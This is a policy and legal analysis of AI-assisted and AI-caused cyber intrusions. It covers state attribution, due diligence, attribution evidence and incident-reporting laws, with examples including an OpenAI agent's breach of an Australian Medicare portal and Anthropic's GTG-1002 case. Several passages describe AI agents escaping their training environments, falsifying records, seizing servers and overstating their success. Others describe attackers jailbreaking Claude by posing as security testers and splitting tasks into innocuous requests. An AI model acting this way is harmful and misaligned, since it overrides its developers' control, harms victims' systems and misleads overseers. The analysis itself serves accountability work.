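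Attribution would be simpler if an American official had ordered OpenAI to enter the portal. The conduct would then be attributable to the United States under Article 8, whether or not the government paid the company. The order would be hard to prove, because the evidence would be in the records of OpenAI and the American government.

A state can also become responsible for an act by adopting it as its own afterwards, but approval alone is not enough. The leading example began in November 1979, when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the hostages would stay until the United States met certain demands, and the Court held that this made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state. By that standard, the Medicare breach would not become an act of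 the United States if an American president said that OpenAI had done nothing wrong, but it might well if the president declared that the United States would keep the files and use the stolen credentials.

### Whether an agent's autonomy changes attribution

These routes were all designed for human conduct, and some scholars doubt that they work for machines that choose their own steps. The lawyer Jaemin Lee argues that state responsibility for AI depends on settling what kind of thing an AI system is. If systems eventually escape human control so far that they might need legal personality, he thinks it would be problematic to hold an owner responsible for actions the owner neither knew about nor controlled. A note published by Verfassungsblog (2024), an online forum on public law, argues instead that direct or indirect attribution under the existing Articles can deal with current and future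 systems.

The reply is more convincing where a state runs the system itself. A similar argument in the debate over autonomous weapons holds that an army that fields a weapon is responsible for what the weapon does, because its officers chose to use it. Another proposal would treat a fully autonomous weapon as a state organ, so that the state could not escape responsibility by showing that nobody foresaw the attack. That may not be necessary. A soldier who robs a shop while on leave acts as a private person, so his state is not responsible for the theft. But an AI agent run by a ministry has no private capacity, so it is hard to see which of its actions would fall outside the ministry's official business.

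None of this helps Australia hold the United States responsible. Even if every step the agent took were OpenAI's own act, Australia would still lack a link between OpenAI and the American government, just as it would if an OpenAI employee had broken into the portal by hand. Autonomy could still obscure human agency, as Chen and colleagues warned. A government that did order an intrusion could claim that the agent had exceeded its limits, and the victim would need the agent's instructions to disprove that claim.

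### Whether entry alone breaches sovereignty

Even if Australia could attribute the breach to the United States, it would still have to name the obligation that the United States had broken. The obvious candidate is respect for sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, including the computers there. States disagree about whether entering a foreign computer system violates sovereignty.

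France's armed forces ministry argued in 2019 that any cyberattack by another state on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. The African Union took a similar position in 2024 on behalf of its 55 members, saying that a state's unauthorised access to computer infrastructure in another state is unlawful however little harm it causes. The Medicare break-in would have been unlawful under both positions as soon as the server executed the agent's commands, if the agent's conduct had been attributable to a state.

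Britain takes the opposite position. Its attorney general argued in 2018 that sovereignty does not create a separate rule against cyber operations, so an operation is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercing a state in matters that it may decide for itself. The agent's search for a figure on skin medicines was not coercion. The Pentagon's senior lawyer took a similar view in 2020, saying that state practice was not consistent enough to show a general prohibition on entering foreign networks without consent. The United States would therefore probably deny that it had broken international law, even if it accepted that the agent's conduct was its own.

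Canada is among the states that fall between these positions. It considers the scale and effects of an operation, and sees no violation where the effects are negligible. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by an international group of experts, reports agreement that physical damage and interference with inherently governmental functions, such as elections, can violate sovereignty, but no agreement on lesser intrusions. The Medicare agent read files and left some behind, and the portal kept working until Services Australia took it down as a precaution three months later. These effects are probably too small to count as a violation under an approach that depends on effects.

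The French and African position draws a clear line for governments and gives intruders no legal advantage for being careful. But nearly every capable state secretly breaks this rule by spying on other states' networks, which makes it hard to establish as customary law. The dispute over sovereignty is therefore unlikely to end soon, and a victim state's legal position will depend partly on which view it has already endorsed.

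### The due diligence route

Australia could try to claim that the United States breached its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory or from activities it controls. This claim would not require Australia to attribute the agent's conduct to the United States. The wrongful act would be the American government's own failure to restrain OpenAI, and a government's omissions are always attributable to the state.

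The duty's modern form goes back to the *Corfu Channel* case (1949). In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Although nobody proved who had laid the mines, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, because a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court inferred that Albania knew about the mines because it kept such a close watch on the channel that anyone laying them would probably have been seen. The mines' presence in Albanian waters was not enough by itself to establish that knowledge. Since Albania knew, it should have warned the ships.

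Australia's first obstacle is showing what the American government knew. There is no public sign that it knew about the Medicare breach before OpenAI reported it to Australia, and OpenAI found out only in August. A company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. A state can also be at fault for a risk that it should have known about, as the judges in *Bosnia Genocide* held for the duty to prevent genocide. But the Medicare breach happened in June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion became public. If another OpenAI agent broke into a foreign ministry today, the American government could not plausibly claim to be surprised, because OpenAI's notifications to more than 100 organisations have put every government on notice of the general risk.

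The second issue is what steps would have been reasonable. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over paper mills on their shared river, the Court held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise public and private operators. Argentina did not prove that the mills had caused unlawful pollution, but Uruguay lost on a procedural point because it had failed to give Argentina the notice that a river treaty required.

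The Court developed the duty further in its advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025. It advised that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and that the breach is the state's own failure, so nobody has to attribute the emissions to the state. Whether a state has been diligent depends on factors such as its means, the scientific evidence and the seriousness of the threatened harm. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but its reasoning about private companies could be adapted to AI developers.

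For frontier developers, comparable steps might include rules on containing agents during training, inspections to enforce them, and a duty to report intrusions so that the government can warn the victim. OpenAI's fixes are some evidence of what was feasible. The company now blocks live internet access in the training environments concerned and serves saved copies of web pages instead. It also claims that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff. Australia could argue that a careful regulator would have required such measures earlier. The United States could answer that they were not yet normal practice in June, and that diligence is not legally judged by hindsight.

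The third obstacle is the seriousness of the harm. The environmental cases require significant harm, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* limits the cyber version of the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor. The hospital death in the first section would be a much better test case. Under the climate opinion, many small contributions can add up to significant harm, and a state might argue the same about repeated intrusions by the same company's agents. That would be a new argument, and separate intrusions do not combine the way emissions do in the atmosphere.

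States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts involving information technology. France and several other European states treat the duty as binding. Britain has argued that there is not yet enough state practice to establish a binding duty for cyber operations. Australia's position, published in 2017, is that a state that knows of a wrongful act from its territory, and is able to end it, should take reasonable steps to do so. By that standard Australia would have little to complain about, because the intrusion ended before either government knew of it.

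### What an injured state may claim or do

If Australia could prove that the United States had breached an international obligation, the Articles would require the United States to stop any continuing violation and, where circumstances required it, offer assurances against repetition. The United States would also owe full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, compensating for financial loss or giving satisfaction, such as a formal acknowledgement or apology. For the Medicare breach, compensation might cover the cost of investigating and securing the portal. The apology in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) does not count as satisfaction between states, because the company made it on its own behalf. A few treaties make states pay for damage even when they have not breached an obligation, notably for damage from falling space objects, but none covers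 AI.

Australia would also struggle to find a court to hear its case. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, during the *Nicaragua* dispute.

Australia could protest, cancel official visits or expel diplomats without a legal finding against another state. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation, would normally be unlawful. They are allowed only in response to an earlier unlawful act by the state they target, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case (1997), a dispute over a dam on the Danube. This requirement prevents states from excusing their own violations merely by accusing another state.

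The injured state may decide for itself that a breach has occurred, without waiting for a court to rule, but it does so at its own risk. If it is wrong about the facts, the attribution or the law, its countermeasure is itself a wrongful act. Even when there was a breach, the injured state must first demand that the other state comply and, except in urgent cases, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end once the other state complies.

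If Australia had distrusted OpenAI's account and ordered its signals agency to copy the agent's transcripts from servers in the United States, it would have violated American rights on the French view of sovereignty. Australia could not have justified the copying as a countermeasure, because the United States had committed no known breach of international law. The Articles allow a state to plead necessity without any earlier wrong, but only when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach of a statistics portal would not meet that test, though an agent still moving through a hospital network might.

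Australia can use its own law against the company. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out the most relevant of the 18 recommendations. One is that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within fixed times. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the parliamentary committee they would welcome such a requirement. Another is that the government explore legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses.

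A further recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. The offence would resemble due diligence, but the duty would fall on the developer rather than its government. Prosecutors would therefore not need to show that anyone had ordered the act or that the company was connected with a state. They would still need evidence of what the company knew and did, most of which is held in the United States. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

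## AI-assisted intrusions blamed on states

OpenAI admitted that its own agents had caused the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, but people who deliberately use AI to break into networks try to stay hidden, so others have to identify them. In the best-known case, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to spy on companies and governments in September 2025. Anthropic said publicly that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but published almost nothing that would let outsiders check the claim.

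### What Anthropic disclosed about GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. The attackers had built a system around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and split the work into small requests that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it copied.

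Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its records establish that people chose the victims and authorised the break-ins, so the intrusions were not caused by a test that went wrong or an agent acting without orders.

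The claim about China has much less support. Anthropic's 13-page report does not explain how the company connected the group to the Chinese state. It names no victims and gives no network addresses, account details or samples of the attackers' code. SecureWorld's article *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company as having "high confidence" in the attribution, but the full report contains no such statement. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only what the group did with Claude.

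Security researchers are used to seeing more evidence than Anthropic published. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant accused a unit of China's army of stealing data from at least 141 organisations. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, recounts that Mandiant described the buildings where it thought the hackers worked and identified three of the people involved. Mandiant also released more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and digital fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations could search for on their own networks. A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, criticises Anthropic for releasing none. The criticism is fair, because without indicators an organisation cannot tell from the report whether the same group attacked it. Anthropic did notify some of the affected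 organisations and share information with the authorities, who may have seen better evidence than the public has.

Others doubted that AI had changed attacks much. Cisco Talos' *It's not personal, it's just business* argues that AI makes existing attack methods easier without adding new ones, and still needs skilled supervision. Anthropic's own findings partly support this view. The group relied mainly on freely available tools, and Claude often exaggerated its success, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

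Published evidence can still be disputed. In 2013 China's foreign ministry dismissed Mandiant's accusation as "groundless criticism", and its defence ministry objected that attackers can steal IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Jeffrey Carr, who headed another security firm, argued that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits or a false flag, meaning evidence planted to incriminate someone else. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers from the army unit Mandiant had accused. Mandiant had given its critics particular steps to challenge, whereas Anthropic has published no reasoning for its claim, so Beijing can simply deny it.

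### The attacks of autumn 2026

GTG-1002 had to build its own system and deceive a commercial model. By autumn 2026 attackers could download ARTEX, a ready-made system that a developer using the name Autumn-27 had released in July as a free tool for authorised security testing. An operator types a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them.

The FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, in an alert on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) quotes the bureau's finding that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX has no model of its own. Operators can connect it to Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, but the FBI reported that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models,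 which showed few safeguards when the operator described the work as a security test. The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub in October and denied any part in the attacks, but copies still circulate.

Very different groups use the tool, as the incidents listed in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) show:

| Attack involving ARTEX | Who named a culprit | Culprit |
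|---|---|---|
| Customers of the backup service ConnectWise, October | Microsoft | Storm-0940, a group Microsoft links to China |
| More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | CrowdStrike | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group |
| More than 90 organisations, with about 8.2 million records stolen | South Korean police | A criminal gang, with seven arrests |
| Three large South Korean banks | Nobody | Unknown, though the attacker used Chinese |

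The scale of these attacks is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ConnectWise attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this figure counts attempted sign-ins, and iAfrica reports that the security firm Huntress found at least 162 actual compromises. iAfrica also reports that Vapor Panda breached at least nine organisations, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) gives about 140. The lower figures are safer to use until someone publishes the underlying evidence.

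The FBI's alert attributes the attacks only to various malicious actors. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) notes that the bureau did not accuse any government, although Microsoft and CrowdStrike had linked attacks to China.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was just as careful after an intrusion into its own systems. According to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), the Commission detected the intrusion on 22 October, confirmed it four days later and took several applications offline. It made no public statement until 19 November, after Politico had reported the intrusion. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, then described "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, but would not name the tool or say who was responsible. He said the Commission had found no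 evidence of a data breach affecting its staff "as a whole", which does not exclude a smaller breach.

The tool was probably ARTEX. Politico and an EU official who spoke to news agencies both identified it, according to La Opinión's *Comisión Europea sufrió una serie de ciberataques asistidos por Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, had warned on 5 November of similar attacks on the bodies it protects, "highly likely" involving ARTEX. A Chinese engineer made ARTEX, but anyone can download it, so its use is weak evidence that the attacker was Chinese and even weaker evidence that the Chinese government ordered the attack.

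### From network traces to a named culprit

Investigators usually begin with traces on the victim's network, such as addresses, malicious files, timestamps and text. A single trace is rarely conclusive. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, contained the word "myrtus". Some experts read it as a biblical allusion that pointed to Israel, and others as short for "my remote terminal units", a kind of industrial equipment. Investigators learn more by linking incidents. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", and the same mistake in another attack would suggest the same people were behind it. Davis and colleagues recommend following hacking groups over many attacks, for years if necessary.

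AI makes it harder to tell which incidents are linked. If a model writes fresh code for each target, investigators have fewer recurring programming habits to recognise. If many groups use ARTEX, investigators may mistake unrelated attacks for a single campaign.

Attackers can also plant false clues. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. Many people blamed jihadists. By June the security company FireEye had traced the attack to a group linked to the Russian government.

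Investigators might be able to trace the machines to a person through accounts and payments. An AI company may know who registered an account, how they paid and where they logged in from. But the account holder may be another victim. Amazon ran decoy computers that recorded ARTEX agents in October and November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, one group stole the keys that customers use to access commercial AI models, then used them to pay for the search for more keys. Anyone who traced that activity to an account would have found the customer whose key the group had stolen.

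The model's logs can show the operators' instructions, working hours and choice of targets. These are clues to where the operators live and whom they work for, but operators can write in a foreign language or work at night to mislead investigators. An agent's reports of its own success are also unreliable, and Amazon could not verify what ARTEX agents claimed to have done outside its decoys. Each provider sees only the work done with its own models. The attacker who targeted the South Korean banks combined ARTEX with Claude Code, so Anthropic's logs alone might not have revealed the whole attack.

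When no provider comes forward, investigators can try to identify the model from its behaviour. Speed can show that software was at work, as it did when GTG-1002 carried out several operations per second, but it can't identify the model. The wording of commands and typical mistakes might narrow the choice, though an operator could disguise these by retraining the model or telling it to imitate another. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July intrusion and still could not tell which model had powered it. Even a correct identification would not by itself reveal the attacker, because the model would have many users.

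Targets and motive help investigators identify plausible suspects. GTG-1002's choice of technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies fits Chinese espionage, but other intelligence services want the same information. The Bangladesh robbery looked like ordinary crime until American officials suggested that North Korea was involved. Automation makes motive a poorer guide, because an operator who can easily attack hundreds of organisations has less need to choose them carefully.

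Secret intelligence is often the best evidence that a government ordered an intrusion. An intercepted conversation or an informant can reveal an instruction that never passed through the victim's network. Few countries have such sources. Informants can lie, and a government that knows someone is listening can stage a conversation.

Much of this evidence is missing when the attacker runs a private copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The developer then has no account, payment or log to hand over, and it cannot notice the attack the way Anthropic did when GTG-1002's sustained activity triggered its detection systems. An attacker using a DeepSeek model may instead be buying access to it on DeepSeek's own servers. In that case there may be logs, but a Chinese company would hold them. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt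 now* predicts that open-weight models will put stronger hacking abilities within reach of more malicious groups.

Attackers' carelessness has made up for some of the lost evidence. Analysts learned which models attackers preferred by examining the attackers' ARTEX control panels. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 such panels exposed on the internet, though some may have belonged to legitimate testers. A competent intelligence service would probably not leave its panel exposed.

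### Obstacles to sharing the evidence

Governments often withhold evidence to protect their sources. In October 2016 the United States accused senior Russian officials of hacking the Democratic National Committee, but gave no supporting evidence. American agencies published technical details and samples of malicious code in December, though *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that these did little to confirm the accusation. An intelligence report in January 2017 left out most of the evidence.

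Companies also have secrets to protect. Security firms compete on their investigative methods, and a victim's files may contain product designs. An AI developer that published its full evidence might reveal how it detects misuse. Its logs also contain private information about customers, including those whose access keys an attacker has stolen. The developer would have to separate these customers' requests from the attacker's before sharing anything.

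A government that needs records from a company abroad normally asks the other country's government to obtain them, a procedure called mutual legal assistance. In 2013 a White House review group estimated that American authorities took about ten months on average to answer such requests, while an intruder using ARTEX may need less than three hours. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, helps its members share digital evidence, but China and Russia have not joined it. Davis and colleagues also found that many states lacked the laws or skills to collect such evidence. These delays and gaps make it important to preserve evidence early. Soha reports that the FBI asked victims of ARTEX to save their logs before cancelling stolen credentials, as long as this did not delay urgent containment.

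Publishing evidence can also show attackers what to change. Mandiant admitted that its indicators would become useless sooner once the hackers knew about them. If investigators treated one kind of trace as decisive, capable attackers would learn to forge it. Publishing the exact instructions that deceived Claude would help researchers judge Anthropic's account, but other attackers could copy them.

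None of these obstacles justifies a government or company withholding all of its reasoning. Anthropic could have said whether its conclusion about China came from payments, working hours, a government tip or something else, without revealing the details.

### What UN norms require of an accuser

In 2015, a UN group of experts agreed on voluntary norms that cover accusations as well as due diligence. Under one norm, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. In a separate passage on international law, the experts said that states should substantiate accusations that another state has organised or carried out wrongful acts. In 2021, a later group suggested that victims weigh the incident's technical features, its scale and the results of any consultations with the other states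 concerned.

Neither group defined substantiation, so it could mean showing evidence privately to the accused government or publishing it. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* explains that the 2015 norms became politically binding when all UN members endorsed them in 2021, but argues that agreement alone is not enough. A state that makes an unsupported accusation may lose credibility, but no UN body will examine its evidence. The norms also address states, whereas a company accused China in the GTG-1002 case.

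### Proposals for an independent attribution body

Davis and colleagues proposed filling this gap with a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. It would have 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research institutes, drawn from rival countries so that no one government could easily dominate. Victims would apply for an investigation, and the Consortium would choose which cases to take. Members would analyse the evidence separately, so that companies could keep their methods private, and then try to agree. After letting the parties concerned respond, they would publish their evidence, level of confidence and any minority opinion, but would not recommend punishment.

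Governments could give the Consortium information but could not be members. Davis and colleagues argue that states make accusations for political purposes, often refuse to show their evidence and would steer the Consortium away from their own operations. Microsoft, which paid for the study, had proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which its member states run. A paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, went further and proposed a council of states that would also settle disputes and have a role in enforcement. A reader's comment on the Internet Governance Project's website notes that Microsoft later favoured a non-governmental body, and adds that such a body would need legal immunity.

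Eichensehr's *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* points out that companies and researchers already attribute attacks without a central institution, which would take considerable time to set up. They often name culprits faster and in more detail than governments, and they also do so when governments stay silent. This works well when several firms can examine the same malicious files and correct one another's mistakes, but poorly for GTG-1002, because the most important records were Anthropic's and no other firm could check them.

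The Consortium would also have trouble with such a case. Davis and colleagues expected much of the evidence to be on the victim's network, where an applicant would willingly provide it. In an AI-assisted attack, the model provider may hold the best evidence, and the Consortium could not force it to cooperate. Some of the Consortium's expert members might also work for the provider or its competitors.

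Governments are unlikely to give up the decision to name a culprit, because an accusation creates pressure to respond and they want to control the timing. As of 2017, the United States had never officially blamed China for stealing 21.5 million government personnel records in a breach discovered in 2015, although many people believed China was responsible. Governments also use accusations as diplomatic pressure, which CERT-EU judged was probably the purpose of German accusations against Russia in 2025. An international body that published findings on its own schedule could force a government into a confrontation it had chosen to avoid.

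A technical finding can still be made separately from a political one. After the attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, a coalition of security companies called Operation Blockbuster linked it to other attacks by a group the coalition named Lazarus. The coalition did not name a state. The American government had separately blamed North Korea, and readers could judge how well the coalition's evidence supported that conclusion.

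Separating the investigation from the accusation will not always protect governments from pressure. If investigators traced an attack to a military building, everyone would know which state they meant. In many cases, though, they could answer narrower questions and leave the accusation to governments. For GTG-1002, an outside panel could check whether people had directed the attacks and whether the accounts were connected with one another and with China. Governments could then decide whether to accuse the Chinese government.

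## Reporting duties in the European Union and the United States

An outside panel could examine Anthropic's records on GTG-1002 only with Anthropic's permission, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to a regulator. These laws are new and have large gaps. Based on the published facts, none would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, and none requires a company to warn a foreign government.

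### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or running power grids, or built into certain regulated products. Article 55 covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with Article 55. The two American laws cover only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In December 2026 the rules stood as follows:

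| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (start date disputable, see below) | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities or the EU's AI Office | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No | Possible with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
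| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Same | "Without undue delay" | No | Same |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that signed it, to the same bodies | Same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not on their own | Same |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | State officials may inform the federal government; the law names no foreign authority |
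| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, to a new state office | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same as California | No duty to inform foreign governments |

Sidhu and colleagues explain that the Article 73 deadlines depend on the type of harm, so a company has to classify an incident before it knows its reporting deadline.

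It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the duty as in force from 2 August 2026. But a few days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by purpose and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, a provider could plausibly argue that it has nothing to report until then.

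Some deaths will fall outside Article 73 even after those dates. For medical devices, and for some systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights (SpringLex, 2024). If a hospital's AI-controlled infusion pump killed a patient, the manufacturer would report the death under the rules for medical devices. This avoids duplicate paperwork but means that no single European authority will receive every report of a death involving AI.

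Article 55 is more relevant to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission published a reporting template for it in November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) links the template to the ninth commitment in the Code of Practice. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the Code as voluntary guidance for showing compliance with binding duties. A company that refuses to sign the Code must therefore still report without undue delay, but it has not accepted the Code's fixed deadlines. One of these is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that could include an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

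However, the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether Article 55 covers unreleased research models like those behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion and the Medicare breach.

Regulators can follow up reports made under the European duties. Orrick explains that the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office will receive the incident reports on these systems. It can also demand information and carry out remote or on-site inspections, whereas METR's investigators had no comparable powers at OpenAI.

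### California and New York

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- a developer's loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
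- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law reserves for certain single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

The hospital death in the first section would qualify if an agent had escaped its developer's control, even though only one person died. The Medicare breach probably would not, because it injured nobody and OpenAI has not suggested that the agent deceived the company. The Hugging Face intrusion is a closer case, because agents falsified records and took control of OpenAI's servers during a test of hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could still argue that the agents' actions did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

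A report to California can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 does not require the developer to preserve logs, attach them to the report or warn the organisation whose systems an agent has entered, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand logs. State officials may pass a report to the federal government, but they must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. A foreign government would depend on the federal government to share the report, perhaps through a bilateral arrangement such as the new US–China channel.

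The public will also learn little from the reports made in California, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. In its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to submit these reports confidentially. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

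New York will require faster reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, says that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final text uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version would have required much greater harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Developers will report to an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. They will provide the same four items as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger comes from an encyclopaedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and is worth confirming in the statute.

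New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. The difference could matter because a cautious company could delay its determination while it investigates. OpenAI, for example, waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach while it tried to understand the facts.

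### Federal efforts

Both California and New York allow for a reporting rule from Congress or a federal agency to replace their own. California may designate a federal rule as a substitute even if it doesn't require companies to report to the state. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a similar power for New York's new office. A federal rule could therefore give companies a single place to report but leave state officials with less information than they have now.

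No such rule is close to adoption. Two bills introduced in 2024, the Secure AI Act and the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have required federal agencies to track AI vulnerabilities and incidents. Both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took up incident reporting in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The task force also considered how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The administration has not announced mandatory reporting, though it may face more pressure from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of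 Congress.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection for certain monitoring of computer systems and for voluntarily sharing threat information. In September Congress extended the Act only until early December 2026. Unless Congress renews it, companies will lose that protection for future sharing just as the task force asks them to share more. Even with the Act in force, a developer can stay silent about its own agent's intrusion.

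### A stress test of the criteria

Rules that look complete may still miss incidents. To find out why, Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for international escalation on ten cases.

An assessor answers eight questions in order. The first two are whether AI contributed to the event and whether a legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. The third is whether a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone took its weights, or its developer lost control of it. If any of these happened, the case goes to the international level at once, even if nobody was harmed. Otherwise the assessor asks whether the event shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is on a five-point scale, and whether containing it requires other countries' help. The last two questions are whether irreversible damage in one country would affect others and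 whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems share.

Five of the ten cases qualified for international coordination: the GTG-1002 campaign, the Grok deepfakes, psychological harm among chatbot users and two Russian influence operations. Two others led only to an alert, which means sharing information or offering support. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

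Gomez and colleagues excluded the remaining three cases. They left out the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets because it was military. They left out a school shooting because AI had not caused it, although OpenAI had allegedly failed to tell the authorities about the attacker's violent conversations. They also left out an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

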